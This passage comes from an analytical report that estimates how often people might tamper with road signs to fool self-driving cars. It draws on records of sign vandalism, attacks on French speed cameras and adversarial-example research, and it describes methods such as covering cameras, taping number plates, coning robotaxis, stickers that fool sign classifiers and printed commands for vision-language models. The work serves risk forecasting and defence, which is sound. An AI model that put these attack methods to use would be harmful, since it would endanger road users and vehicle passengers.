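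The best-known wave of damage came in 2018. According to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, damage rose from January, after the government announced that it would cut the limit on many two-way roads from 90 to 80 km/h, and rose again from mid-November. The second rise coincided with the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vest") protests, which began on 17 November. An interior ministry spokesman told CNN (2019) that demonstrators had damaged 60% of the country's fixed speed cameras by 10 January 2019.

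France had 1,989 fixed cameras in 2018, according to a Senate budget report, *Rapport général* (de Montgolfier and Gabouty, 2019), so the spokesman's figure means that about 1,200 were damaged in under eight weeks. That total presumably includes cameras that needed only cleaning.

Later ministry figures separate light damage from destruction. In *Dégradations des radars automatiques*, Gouttefarde (2018) asked for monthly counts and the share of cameras affected. The reply, in March 2021, gave totals for four years and for cameras of every type, but neither of the requested figures. The yearly rates below assume an average of about 4,300 cameras in service, based on the Senate report.

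| Damage, January 2017 to January 2021 | Number | Per 100 cameras per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 24,160 | about 140 |
| Heavy | 1,948 | about 11 |
| Total destruction | 1,663 | about 10 |

A rate of 140 per 100 is possible because vandals can attack the same camera several times. All three rates are probably too low for unattended roadside cameras, since around 900 of the 4,300 were mobile units that police used from vehicles. Leaving those out would raise each rate by about a quarter.

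Vandals destroyed or badly damaged about 21 cameras per 100 each year. The best American estimate for signs, from North Carolina, is three or four replaced per 100, including some damaged by accident. The countries, years and definitions differ, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of five times or more. Speed cameras probably attract more attacks because they cost drivers money, unlike signs such as curve warnings.

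The rate also changed sharply. According to the ministry, vandals destroyed nearly a quarter of all fixed cameras, or almost 500, between November 2018 and March 2019. At that pace, they would have destroyed about 60% in a year. The Senate report gives some independent support, because the number of fixed cameras in service fell by 536 between the end of 2018 and September 2019.

Even so, the protests do not account for most of the destruction. Subtracting 500 from the four-year total leaves more than 1,100 cameras destroyed in the other 44 months, or about 7 per 100 cameras per year. The true rate is lower if protesters also destroyed many cameras of other types that winter. The other 44 months were not all quiet, since they include the anger over the 80 km/h limit.

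There had been local waves before. Le Roch, in *radars*, told the government that in 2013 vandals had destroyed 41 of the 109 cameras in Brittany (38%). That year was probably unusual, since a deputy chose to raise the matter.

Damage later fell, and by 2022 it was close to its 2016 level, according to the ministry's reply to *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (Lelouis, 2023), which asked for yearly figures. By then the protests had faded, and the government had replaced the destroyed cameras with turret-shaped ones that are harder to reach. Because both changes happened at around the same time, we can't tell from the totals which mattered more. Damage has continued, judging by the title of The Connexion's *Drop in French radar fine income in 2024 after damage to cameras*.

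The damage added a little over €30 million to maintenance costs in 2018 and, according to the Senate report, caused most of a 16% fall in automated enforcement in 2019. Camera fines brought in €824 million in 2017 and were forecast to bring in €600 million in 2019.

It is less clear whether anyone died as a result. The head of France's road safety agency told a radio station that the damage would lead to deaths. But road deaths fell to a record low of 3,392 in 2018 and seemed to keep falling in the first half of 2019, when hundreds of cameras were out of action. In the third quarter there were 35 more deaths than a year earlier. National death totals can't show whether the damage killed anyone, because the lower speed limit overlapped with it and may have hidden any harm. The ministry considered it indisputable that the limit and related measures had saved lives, but de Montgolfier and Gabouty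 were more cautious, because most crashes have several causes.

### Breaking a camera or fooling it

The French attackers used hammers, fire, paint and bags. De Montgolfier and Gabouty mention people who put a bag over a camera so that it could not read number plates. They think such vandalism helped reduce the share of recorded offences that led to a fine, from 75.8% in 2017 to 66.5% in 2018 for French-registered vehicles, although technical faults also contributed.

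Putting a bag over a speed camera attacks machine perception by blinding the camera without deceiving it. The camera stops producing usable pictures, and eventually a technician comes to see why. None of these French accounts describes anyone making a camera record a false speed or the wrong plate. That would have taken more skill and brought the attackers little extra benefit, since a blinded camera issues no fines either. It would also have been a poor form of protest. The French interior minister complained of people posing on social networks beside burnt cameras, but a camera that was only making mistakes would show no visible damage.

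Something similar happened in London when its ultra-low emission zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles, expanded in 2023. Opponents stole the zone's plate-reading cameras, covered them and cut their cables.

Drivers who cover or alter their own number plates, by contrast, want the camera network to keep working but miss their car. A tinted cover or a smear of mud hides the plate, while tape that turns one letter into another causes a misreading that may send the fine to a stranger. The tape is closer to the stickers that made a classifier output "Speed Limit 45" for a stop sign, except that it also fools people. Like the Colorado driver with the traffic-light transmitter, these drivers have good reason to keep quiet, so police and camera operators will notice only some cases.

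### Driverless cars

In July 2023 a San Francisco activist group, Safe Street Rebel, found that it could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The car stayed where it was until somebody took the cone away. The group published videos of the method and encouraged others to copy it, shortly before state regulators were due to vote on letting Cruise and Waymo expand their driverless taxi services.

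The car's sensors detected the cone, but it probably did not deceive them, because there really was an object on the bonnet and stopping was a reasonable response. The activists exploited the car's caution, much as a pedestrian does by stepping in front of it. Deceiving a car into missing a stop sign is more dangerous, because the car may hit another vehicle instead of just blocking the street.

Other attackers damaged the cars themselves. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo taxi and set it on fire, and during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025 people burned several more. These attacks did not depend on how the car perceives the road and would have worked equally well on an ordinary parked car. They are evidence that some people are hostile to driverless cars, or find them convenient targets, but not that anyone wants to fool their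 software. Calculating a rate of attack would require a count of attacks and of the vehicles in service, not just individual episodes.

### Altered signs outside research

None of the sign counts, prosecutions and message-board hacks described so far, and none of the attacks on cameras and driverless taxis, includes a case outside research of somebody altering a sign or road marking to fool a vehicle's software. This does not show that such alterations never happen.

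The people who compiled those records were not looking for attacks on machine vision. The counts of damaged signs end in 2006, when very few cars could read a sign. Even today, a road crew would probably log odd stickers as ordinary graffiti, if they logged them at all.

Whether anyone outside research has altered a sign to deceive a car remains an open question without a search designed to find such cases. The search would have to cover police and court records, news reports, and the crash and fault reports that manufacturers send to regulators, over stated years and with stated search terms. A proper null result would also require knowing how many sign-reading vehicles were on the road in those years, and how likely it was that anyone would have recognised an attack.

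## Working out an attack rate from incomplete records

Fifty stolen signs a year would be a crime wave in a village with 200 signs, but hardly noticeable in a state with a million. To turn a count into a rate, divide the incidents by the number of signs and by the length of the count:

incidence = incidents ÷ (signs × years)

By this formula, the US Forest Service's figures give an incidence of 24,000 ruined signs ÷ (396,000 signs × 1 year), or 6% a year. The incidence in Iowa can't be calculated, because Harris reported 850 to 1,100 incidents a year but not how many signs the five counties had. It would be between 4% and 6% a year if they had 20,000 signs, and half that if they had 40,000.

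The formula counts incidents, so it can count the same post several times. According to The Ironton Tribune's *Missing stop sign more than inconvenience* (2012), the stop sign at one junction in Lawrence County, Ohio, kept disappearing within days of being replaced. If a sign like that disappeared every week, it would add 52 incidents a year. In a county with 1,000 signs, that is an incidence of 5.2%, even if nobody touched the other 999.

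### How many signs are missing at once

A stolen stop sign endangers drivers only until a crew replaces it, so the risk also depends on the repair time:

share of signs missing at any moment = incidence × days until repair ÷ 365

If thieves take 1% of signs a year and crews replace each one in two days, the share missing at any given time is 0.01 × 2 ÷ 365, or about 1 in 18,000. If thieves take 10% a year and crews need 14 days to replace each one, the share is about 1 in 260, which is 70 times as high.

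| Signs taken per year | Missing for 2 days | Missing for 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 18,250 | 1 in 2,610 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,825 | 1 in 260 |

The 1% figure is a plausible annual rate for theft. In North Carolina, people damaged or took 3% to 4% of signs each year, and in Iowa, theft made up about a third of incidents. Together, these suggest a theft rate of a little over 1%. The 10% figure is a popular but poorly supported estimate for all vandalism, so it is almost certainly too high for missing signs.

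Everyday experience also counts against the high estimate. A driver who passes ten stop signs a day passes 3,650 a year. If 1 in 260 were missing, that driver would come across a missing sign about 14 times a year, which would be hard to overlook on a familiar route. If 1 in 18,000 were missing, it would happen about once in five years.

Doubling either the incidence or the repair time doubles the estimate. In the table, incidence varies tenfold and repair time sevenfold, which together produce the 70-fold range. Better data on repair times would still improve the estimate most, because a sign can stay missing or damaged for anything from hours to years, while the better counts already put the incidence of all vandalism between 3% and 6%.

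The Federal Highway Administration's *Maintenance of Signs and Sign Supports for Local Roads and Streets*, a handbook for road crews, recommends replacing stop signs and other regulatory signs within hours, warning signs within three days, and guide signs generally within two weeks. For regulatory signs, this period starts when the agency learns of the problem, not when the sign disappears. In the Florida case, at least 11 people noticed the fallen stop sign and none of them reported it. If a sign lies on the ground for three days before anyone calls, and the crew then takes six hours to replace it, an instant repair would have shortened the time without a sign by only 8%.

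The handbook also tells agencies to record when they learn of a missing regulatory sign and when they replace it. An agency that does this can calculate its repair times, but it won't know how long the signs were missing before they were reported.

Actual repairs can be much slower. In North Carolina, 44% of rejected signs were still up a year later, so crews working at a steady pace would have needed about ten months to take down half of them. Many of these signs had only faded, so crews may have treated them as less urgent than missing signs.

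### Damage that stays up between inspections

People are less likely to report a painted or dented sign to the road agency than a missing one, so a damaged sign may stay up until the next inspection. In North Carolina, that could be one, two or three years away, depending on the road. In the study by Immaneni and colleagues, North Carolina crews rejected 78 of 1,681 signs for man-made damage, or about 1 in 22.

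The average share of damaged signs is probably lower than 1 in 22, because the inspectors arrive when damage has had the longest time to build up. If crews replaced every rejected sign straight after an inspection, the share would fall to zero and then climb back to 1 in 22, for an average of about 1 in 43. But they left many rejected signs standing, so the average was between those two figures.

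If thieves take 1% of signs a year and crews replace them in two days, then by this estimate damaged signs are several hundred times as common at any moment as stolen signs awaiting replacement. The yearly rates of damage and theft are similar, so almost all of the difference arises because damage takes much longer to fix.

The same arithmetic applies to adversarial alterations, which inspectors may mistake for harmless graffiti and leave up. Ten altered signs that each stay up for two years give as many days of exposure as 3,650 stolen signs that are each missing for two days. Vehicles could therefore encounter as many altered signs as missing ones even if such attacks were very rare.

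### From 14 crashes to a national figure

The 1981 survey in the Federal Highway Administration manual found 14 fatal crashes in seven jurisdictions over five years, or 14 ÷ (7 × 5) = 0.4 per jurisdiction per year. If the seven were typical, the 50 states together had about 20 such crashes a year.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain. The jurisdictions could easily have had 14 crashes in these five years if their long-run average were anywhere from 8 to 23 per five years, which gives a national range of about 11 to 34 a year.

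Who answered the survey could matter even more. If the jurisdictions that had no information also had no such crashes, the national figure was 2.8 a year. If the seven recognised half of their own cases, it was 40 a year. The calculation also assumes the seven were of average size, which can't be checked because the manual does not name them.

Road crashes killed roughly 50,000 Americans a year around 1980. In the manual's separate list, 12 fatal crashes linked to sign vandalism killed 21 people, an average of 1.75 per crash. At that rate, 20 fatal crashes a year would kill about 35 people, or 1 in 1,400 road deaths. This estimate may be too high, since the list probably favours crashes with several deaths. Even 40 fatal crashes a year would account for only about 1 in 700 road deaths, so tampering was probably a minor cause.

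It also seems that very few acts of tampering killed anyone. If the country had 50 million signs and people tampered with 3% to 4% of them a year, 20 fatal crashes a year would mean one for every 75,000 to 100,000 tampered signs. Tampering with stop signs is more dangerous than average. If they made up a fifth of the incidents, as in Iowa, and nearly all the fatal crashes, there was one fatal crash for every 15,000 to 20,000 tampered stop signs. The number of signs is a rough guess, so these ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

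### What zero recorded attacks can show

Even if a proper search found no adversarial alterations outside research, it would still put an upper limit on how common such attacks could be.

If attacks affect vehicles independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). This chance is about 5% when *r* is 3/*n*, and is lower for any higher rate, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the attack rate. If people notice only a fraction *d* of the attacks, the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*).

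Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table shows what we could conclude if a search found no attacks on these cars.

| Fraction of attacks noticed (*d*) | Highest plausible rate | Attacks over the whole distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per 90 million miles | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1 per 9 million miles | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 per 900,000 miles | 300 |

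The zero is an assumption, since Waymo's safety figures cover crashes, not attempts to fool its cars. The bound also describes the average rate over past driving, which may differ from the rate next year.

More miles would barely change the bound. Waymo's owner, Alphabet, said in October 2026 that the total had passed 300 million miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Using that figure lowers the bound by about 10%, whereas the uncertainty about *d* changes it a hundredfold.

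Plausible assumptions can easily give a *d* of 0.01. Suppose one attack in ten makes the car do something visibly wrong, someone records half of those events, and an investigator connects one in five of the recorded events with the sign. Then *d* is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.01. If the car's map already shows the stop sign, the stickers may have no visible effect, and *d* would be lower.

Even ordinary collisions often go unrecorded. Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes and about 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to police. (The same page elsewhere puts the second figure at nearly 70%.) Operators of driverless cars have to report much smaller bumps. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo's crash record is therefore probably close to complete, but it would not include cases where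 a car misread a sign without hitting anything.

The crash record sets one limit that does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the 271.3 million miles. If an altered stop sign had sent one of its cars into crossing traffic and hurt someone, the crash should be among those 15, whatever cause investigators gave. Such crashes therefore happened at most once every 18 million miles, and probably far less often, since most of the 15 presumably had ordinary causes. Waymo compiles these figures itself, but it uses reports that the federal regulator requires and publishes their identification numbers so that others can check.

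A low national bound also doesn't rule out a higher attack rate in one city. Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, so finding no attacks there would give an upper bound of one per 2.9 million miles on the local rate, about 31 times the bound for the whole fleet.

Attacks on vehicles aren't independent if one altered sign affects many vehicles. Suppose each altered sign on a busy route fools 50 passing Waymo cars. The bound of 3 from a record of zero attacks would then apply to altered signs, and the bound on misreadings would be 150, or one per 1.8 million miles.

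### Records that miss cases or mislabel them

Under-reporting affects some kinds of tampering more than others. A speed camera's operator soon finds out when someone blinds it, but nobody gets an automatic warning when someone defaces a sign with paint. The French camera records are therefore probably more complete than the American sign counts, which may explain part of the gap between the two damage rates.

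Inspectors can miss damage too. Immaneni and colleagues found that some damaged signs were readable by day but hard to read at night, so a daytime inspection would have counted fewer damaged signs.

News coverage distorts both the number of cases and the apparent motives. Suppose hackers change 100 message boards, half with jokes and half with believable road closures, and reporters cover 40% of the jokes but only 4% of the false closures. The news would then include 20 jokes and 2 false closures, so a reader would count 22 hacks instead of 100 and conclude that about 90% were jokes, when only half were.

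News outlets are more likely to report a crash if someone dies, so crashes that caused only minor damage had little chance of getting onto the Federal Highway Administration manual's list. Twelve of the 13 crashes listed were fatal, but that 92% is not a reliable estimate of how often a crash at a vandalised sign kills someone.

Some incidents recorded as vandalism were accidents. If all the broken signs in Iowa were accidents, the recorded total is 1.6 times the true number. The North Carolina study's definition of human damage includes signs that staff crushed by packing them too tightly in storage. Crews can also mistake vandalism for an accident, for instance when someone drives into a post on purpose.

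Often nobody knows what happened to a sign. The Ohio engineer said his stop sign would be "stolen or knocked down or taken down". But even in Iowa, where so many cases are doubtful, mislabelling changes the estimated attack rate by less than a factor of two, which is much less than the uncertainty about repair times or about how many attacks people would notice.

### Differences between places and seasons

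If the 1,681 signs in the North Carolina study were independent observations, the true share with man-made damage would probably be between 3.6% and 5.6%. That range is probably too narrow, because signs in the same division share the same crews, budgets and vandals, and the divisions differed widely.

| Division | Signs inspected | Rejected for man-made damage | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 122 | 1 | 0.8% |
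| 6 | 581 | 34 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 159 | 15 | 9.4% |
| 12 | 344 | 17 | 4.9% |
| 13 | 475 | 11 | 2.3% |

Treating each division as a single observation gives a much wider range, from about 0.5% to 9%. Five observations are too few for a precise range, but this one better reflects the uncertainty about the rest of the state. Inspecting more signs in the same five divisions would reduce that uncertainty less than visiting other divisions.

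The Iowa counties differed just as much. The state total would have been about 55,000 incidents if all 99 counties had matched Pottawattamie's worst year, but no more than 8,000 if they had all been like the three counties with the fewest incidents.

The time of year can bias a short count. In Iowa, 52% of the signs that were shot were hit from October through January, or 13% a month compared with 6% a month in the rest of the year. Tripling a count from those four months would overestimate the yearly total by 56%, and scaling up a count from the other eight would underestimate it by 28%.

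### Incidents, offenders and vehicles

A few thieves can account for many incidents. The three young people in the Florida case admitted taking about 20 signs, and one Iowa organisation had about 40 signs and other devices. Suppose thieves take 40 signs in a year from a county with 1,000 signs and 20,000 residents. A group of three takes 20 of them, and 20 other people take one each. The incidence is 4 per 100 signs, but only 23 people took them, or about 1 in 870 residents. If the group moves away, the number of thieves falls by 13% and the number of thefts by half.

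This also makes the yearly count less reliable than it looks. The group's 20 thefts are not independent, since they all depend on whether three people decide to steal signs that year. A county with 40 thefts by 40 strangers can expect a fairly similar total next year, while one where a single group commits many of the thefts may have far more or far fewer.

The number of vehicles affected depends on where the signs stood. In the Iowa records, 675 incidents involved stop signs on roads whose surface was recorded. Only 74 of those signs, or 11%, were on paved roads. Suppose a stop sign on a paved road faces 1,000 vehicles a day and one on a gravel or dirt road faces 50. If all the signs were out of action for the same length of time, the 11% on paved roads would account for 71% of the vehicles affected.

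The number of incidents is useful for planning a sign shop's budget, but estimating the risk of a crash requires the number of vehicles that pass an altered sign. For an attack on machine vision, only vehicles with vulnerable software count, and on a quiet gravel road a crew may replace the sign before any pass.

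## Whether past tampering predicts attacks on machine vision

In the 2018 xkcd web comic *Self-Driving Issues*, a character worries that someone could crash driverless cars by painting false lines on the road or dropping a cut-out pedestrian onto a highway. He then realises that both tricks would also work on human drivers. When he asks what stops people now, a friend guesses that "most people aren't murderers".

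A few months later, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, challenged the way researchers often used the danger of altered stop signs to justify work on barely visible changes to images. They argued that someone who wanted driverless cars to crash at a junction had no reason to keep the changes tiny. The attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some over and some junctions never had the sign they needed.

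Together, the comic and the paper suggest an argument for not worrying much:

Premise 1: Anyone can already cause crashes by removing or hiding a road sign.

Premise 2: Almost nobody does so in order to kill.

Premise 3: Being able to fool a machine gives nobody a new motive.

Conclusion: Attacks on machine vision will be rare.

Neither source makes the whole argument. The comic is a joke about motives, and Gilmer and colleagues criticised how researchers test defences without forecasting how often anyone would attack. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, added his own view in the paper that it is usually too optimistic to design a system as if attackers were never present, and too pessimistic to assume that they always are.

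### How well the premises hold up

Anyone can cause human drivers to crash by removing or hiding a sign. Thieves do it without meaning to, and the teenager in Ohio needed only plastic wrap and petroleum jelly. Whether the same tampering would work on driverless cars is less certain. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that a knocked-down sign would trick the software every time. A camera can't read a sign lying in a ditch, but a car with the stop sign on its map may stop anyway.

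Removing a sign also can't make a car react to something that isn't there. To make a car brake for no reason, an attacker has to show it a false sign. A stolen stop sign on a pole would work without any specially designed pattern, and it would fool people as well.

There is good but mostly indirect evidence that almost nobody tampers with signs in order to kill. Nobody involved in the thefts, hacks and prosecutions described above is known to have wanted a crash. Even the Los Angeles engineers, who knew exactly how to disrupt a city, chose to cause traffic jams. However, the old lists of fatal crashes do not record motives.

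A bigger problem is that the argument starts from how few people want to kill and concludes that attacks of every kind will be rare. It shows only that attacks *meant to kill* will be rare. People who steal, shoot and paint signs don't want to kill anyone, yet they damage a few per cent of all signs every year, sometimes with fatal results. If fooling cars became a popular prank, attacks could be common even though few people want to kill.

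The claim that fooling a machine gives nobody a new motive is the weakest of the three. Some people fear or resent driverless cars in particular, and few feel that strongly about curve warning signs. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a research review, cites a survey in which 60% of motorists said they were afraid of autonomous vehicles, and mentions attempts to burn test vehicles in Texas. *REVIVE* (2026), which proposes a way for autonomous vehicles to detect vandalism and recover from it, cites a news report of a gang tagging Waymo taxis with passengers inside.

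Money is another possible motive. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a fraud in China in which criminals used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a government facial recognition system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. So people will go to some trouble to deceive machine vision for money. But nobody makes money from a misread stop sign, unless perhaps by staging a crash to claim for injuries.

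So far, only researchers are known to have altered signs to fool vehicle software. They did it to publish the results, which is a new motive for tampering with signs.

### What an altered sign can do that a stolen one can't

Gilmer and colleagues conceded that an attacker may gain from a change that people don't notice, because it is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. Road crews aim to replace a missing stop sign within hours of a report but may leave a few stickers up for years. A prosecutor would also have to show that the stickers were more than graffiti before a court would treat them as an attempt to cause a crash.

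These advantages probably don't tempt many people. Sign thieves already run little risk of getting caught, so an attacker gains little from being able to deny the tampering. Someone who wants to hurt a particular person needs the alteration to last only minutes, and most pranksters want people to notice their work. How long an alteration stays up affects the harm from each attack much more than the number of attacks.

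An altered sign can also target automated vehicles. Stealing a stop sign endangers everyone who uses the junction, including the thief's friends and neighbours, and that risk has kept most tampering fairly mild. A pattern that only software misreads could remove this restraint, because it endangers human drivers only if they are in the automated car's way. The turned signs in Czechoslovakia also targeted a particular group.

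But people who dislike driverless cars already have ways to single them out. A traffic cone on the bonnet stops a chosen car immediately, and it makes a better video than a car missing a stop sign at an empty junction. The cone also hurts nobody, whereas a car that runs a stop sign could kill a pedestrian, which would badly damage a group that protests in the name of street safety, such as Safe Street Rebel. Even so, attacks on machine vision can single out automated vehicles, which changes who gets hurt, and this seems the best reason to expect more attacks than the record of past tampering suggests.

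Another worry is that one design could fool every car with the same software. Goodfellow pointed out that in security the number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. An attacker could test a sticker on his own car and then use it against thousands of others.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, the study behind UC Irvine's 2025 announcement, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models from popular brands. All of these attacks had previously worked on software the attackers had no access to. On the cars, they had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and the software used to design the pattern. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks always worked against one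 function of a commercial system, including one whose original success rate was below 20%. A design may therefore work on every car of one model and on almost nothing else, and laboratory results don't reliably predict which model that will be.

The risk is probably greater for driverless taxis than for private cars, because one company may run a large fleet on the same software. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes an attacker who may know that a vehicle uses a publicly available model and can download a copy to practise on. But *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites tests in which attacks made a detector fail more than 70% of the time without affecting the driving system as a whole, which also includes tracking, planning and control. Companies can also retrain their software, and Raff and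 colleagues suggest that doing so every quarter would make old attacks much less effective. Somebody also has to stick the pattern on each sign by hand, so a shared flaw does not let one person attack a thousand junctions at once, as a computer virus might.

The message-board pranks show how quickly people copy a published method, and methods for fooling sign readers have been public since 2017. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning, and found that 51% had released their code. Yet none of the incidents described above looks like a copy of a sticker experiment.

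The likely reason is that these methods, unlike the message-board guide, leave most of the work to the reader. Someone copying a sticker experiment has to run the code, choose a type of car, print the pattern accurately and hope it works on software the researchers never tested. A printable file known to fool a specific model of car would be much closer to the message-board guide in ease of use. If one appeared online, that would be a good reason to expect more attacks.

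### What attackers do in practice

The best evidence about attackers' methods comes from computer crime. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", by Apruzzese and colleagues, argues that real attackers use simpler methods than the gradient calculations researchers commonly use to design adversarial patterns. These calculations show which small changes to an input will most increase a model's error.

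In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is a weak test because someone reporting a fooled camera might use neither term.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a commercial system that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then examined those closely. The criminals had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, and restyled the company's name or left it out. None of these simple tricks suggested that they had computed gradients, but the researchers acknowledged that they could only be certain by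 asking the attackers. They ended a 2023 talk about the paper by saying that they could not yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

Their method would also have missed the best adversarial pages, because they looked only at pages that had left the system uncertain. If an adversarial page was good enough for the system to classify it as genuine with high confidence, no analyst would have checked it.

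The phishing results are also less reassuring for road safety than the paper's title suggests. These criminals attacked machine vision with some success, using methods that take no special skill. The roadside equivalent would be smearing or half covering a sign until cars misread it. That is no harder than ordinary graffiti, although people are more likely to notice it than a few carefully placed stickers.

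More recent work has added little direct evidence about attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network break-ins, repeats a claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to avoid detection, so it is not independent support. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. It found that all the types of attack it considered could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assumed attackers had information they would rarely have in practice.

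*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could make random changes and keep the best ones, so an attack made without gradients isn't necessarily crude. This is easy on a computer, which can test thousands of versions of a file, but an attacker altering a road sign would have to drive past it for each attempt or find a copy of the car's software to test on.

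Other researchers are more alarmed. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call adversarial examples a "huge risk" to AI in automated driving. The attack and defence methods they review are evidence of what is possible. A post on the Alignment Forum, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, distinguishes open research problems from real-world threats. Adversarial examples can be an important unsolved problem in machine learning even if no criminal ever uses one, so the existence of many papers about them does not show that many attacks are coming.

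### When protection is worth its cost

The expected rate of attack matters to engineers because software trained to resist attacks usually makes more mistakes on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce one comparison in which a protected image classifier was better than an unprotected one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Raff and colleagues give a simple rule for this trade-off. If all mistakes cost the same, protection is worthwhile as long as

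loss of accuracy < share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the unprotected model

If the unprotected model is right 95% of the time and 1% of inputs are attacks, the protected model can lose up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. If only one sign in a million carried an attack, that limit would fall to about 0.0001 points. But an attacker would presumably aim for a more dangerous mistake than the average misreading. If that mistake did a thousand times as much harm, the limit would rise to about 0.1 points. The rule leaves out the cost of training the protected model and assumes that every attack on the unprotected one succeeds.

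Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't need protection against adversarial attacks yet, partly because attackers usually have easier options. But they warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left.

Stealing a stop sign is easy, but it will no longer work against driverless cars if they learn to handle missing signs, as Gilmer and colleagues say they must. Deceptive signs would then be more attractive to anyone who wanted to attack those cars. Making them may also take less skill in future. Researchers have used printed commands against vision-language models, and these are ordinary words that anyone could write on a sign with a marker pen.

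### Which past cases to use as a guide

A forecast depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases chosen as the guide to a new one.

| Past cases | Recorded rate | Main difference from an attack on machine vision |
|---|---|---|
| All sign damage and theft, North Carolina | 3 to 4 per 100 signs a year | Thieves want the sign itself |
| Painted signs only | Less than 0.1 per 100 signs a year | The painters were not trying to fool software |
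| Message-board hacks with physical access, United States | About 2 known cases a year | Many hacks go unrecorded, and the jokes were for human readers |
| French speed cameras destroyed or badly damaged | About 21 per 100 cameras a year | The cameras cost drivers money |

The rate for painted signs is a rough guess because it assumes that paint caused 2% of the incidents in North Carolina, as it did in Iowa. The rate would be higher in cities. There is no comparable rate for hacked message boards because nobody has published a reliable count of the boards. The rates for painted signs and speed cameras alone differ by a factor of more than 200.

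Sign theft has the best data but is a poor guide to deliberate attacks on machine vision, because people often steal signs as souvenirs and fooling a car doesn't provide one. If the attackers are mostly pranksters, the hacking of electronic road message signs is a better comparison. Those hacks needed a little technical knowledge, gave the hackers an audience and came in bursts after publicity.

If the attackers are mostly people with a grievance, the closest precedent is the damage to French speed cameras, because those attackers were also targeting machines that watch the road. But driverless taxis don't fine anyone, and most people can ignore them. The comparison would be stronger if many people came to blame automated vehicles for taking their jobs or blocking their streets. Damage to French cameras also rose and fell sharply with politics, so a quiet year is little evidence that the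 next will be quiet too.

The right comparison depends on who the attackers turn out to be, so averaging these rates would be a mistake. The record fits a forecast of very few attacks in most places and years, with occasional local bursts after a well-publicised trick or a political dispute. It also suggests that most attackers would use crude methods, and that people angry at driverless cars would usually attack the car itself rather than the signs.

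### Deliberate attacks and ordinary damage

The record of vandalism is a much better guide to how often vehicle software will encounter signs altered with no intent to deceive it than to how often people will try to deceive it. A car has to read a speed limit sign that a hunter has shot, whether or not the hunter has anything in common with a future attacker.

In North Carolina, between 1 in 43 and 1 in 22 signs had man-made damage bad enough for inspectors to reject them. At that rate, a car that passes 100 signs a day would encounter two to five with such damage. The estimate is about twenty years old, comes from state roads and leaves out small marks that might still confuse software.

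We are missing an important number, the rate at which software misreads damaged signs. Gilmer and colleagues note that even the best detectors misread some ordinary signs, so engineers must build cars that handle such errors safely. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) presents attack patterns that imitate natural damage. If designed damage can fool a classifier, some real damage might also fool it by chance, though random marks should do so far less often.

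When a car misreads a sign, an engineer may want to know whether someone caused the error on purpose. As an invented example, suppose that 1 sign in 30 has ordinary damage and software misreads 1 in 1,000 of those, while 1 sign in a million has an adversarial alteration that works half the time. Ordinary damage would then cause about 67 misreadings for every one caused by an attack. If the real numbers are similar, the engineer should assume ordinary damage unless there is other evidence, such as the same pattern on several signs.

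Companies that run driverless cars could measure the misreading rate by comparing the signs their cameras detect with the signs on their maps, without knowing why anyone had marked a sign. The same comparison would be a good way to look for real attacks, which might show up as repeated misreadings of a sign that looks almost normal to people. Good results on ordinary damage would not prove that a car is safe from attack, because software that reads signs correctly despite bullet holes and paint could still fail on a pattern designed to fool it.

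### What standards ask of manufacturers

The main international standards treat accidental and deliberate interference separately, and altered signs don't clearly belong to either category. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but its design or performance isn't good enough for the situation. It covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which seems to mean misuse of the car, not of road signs. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

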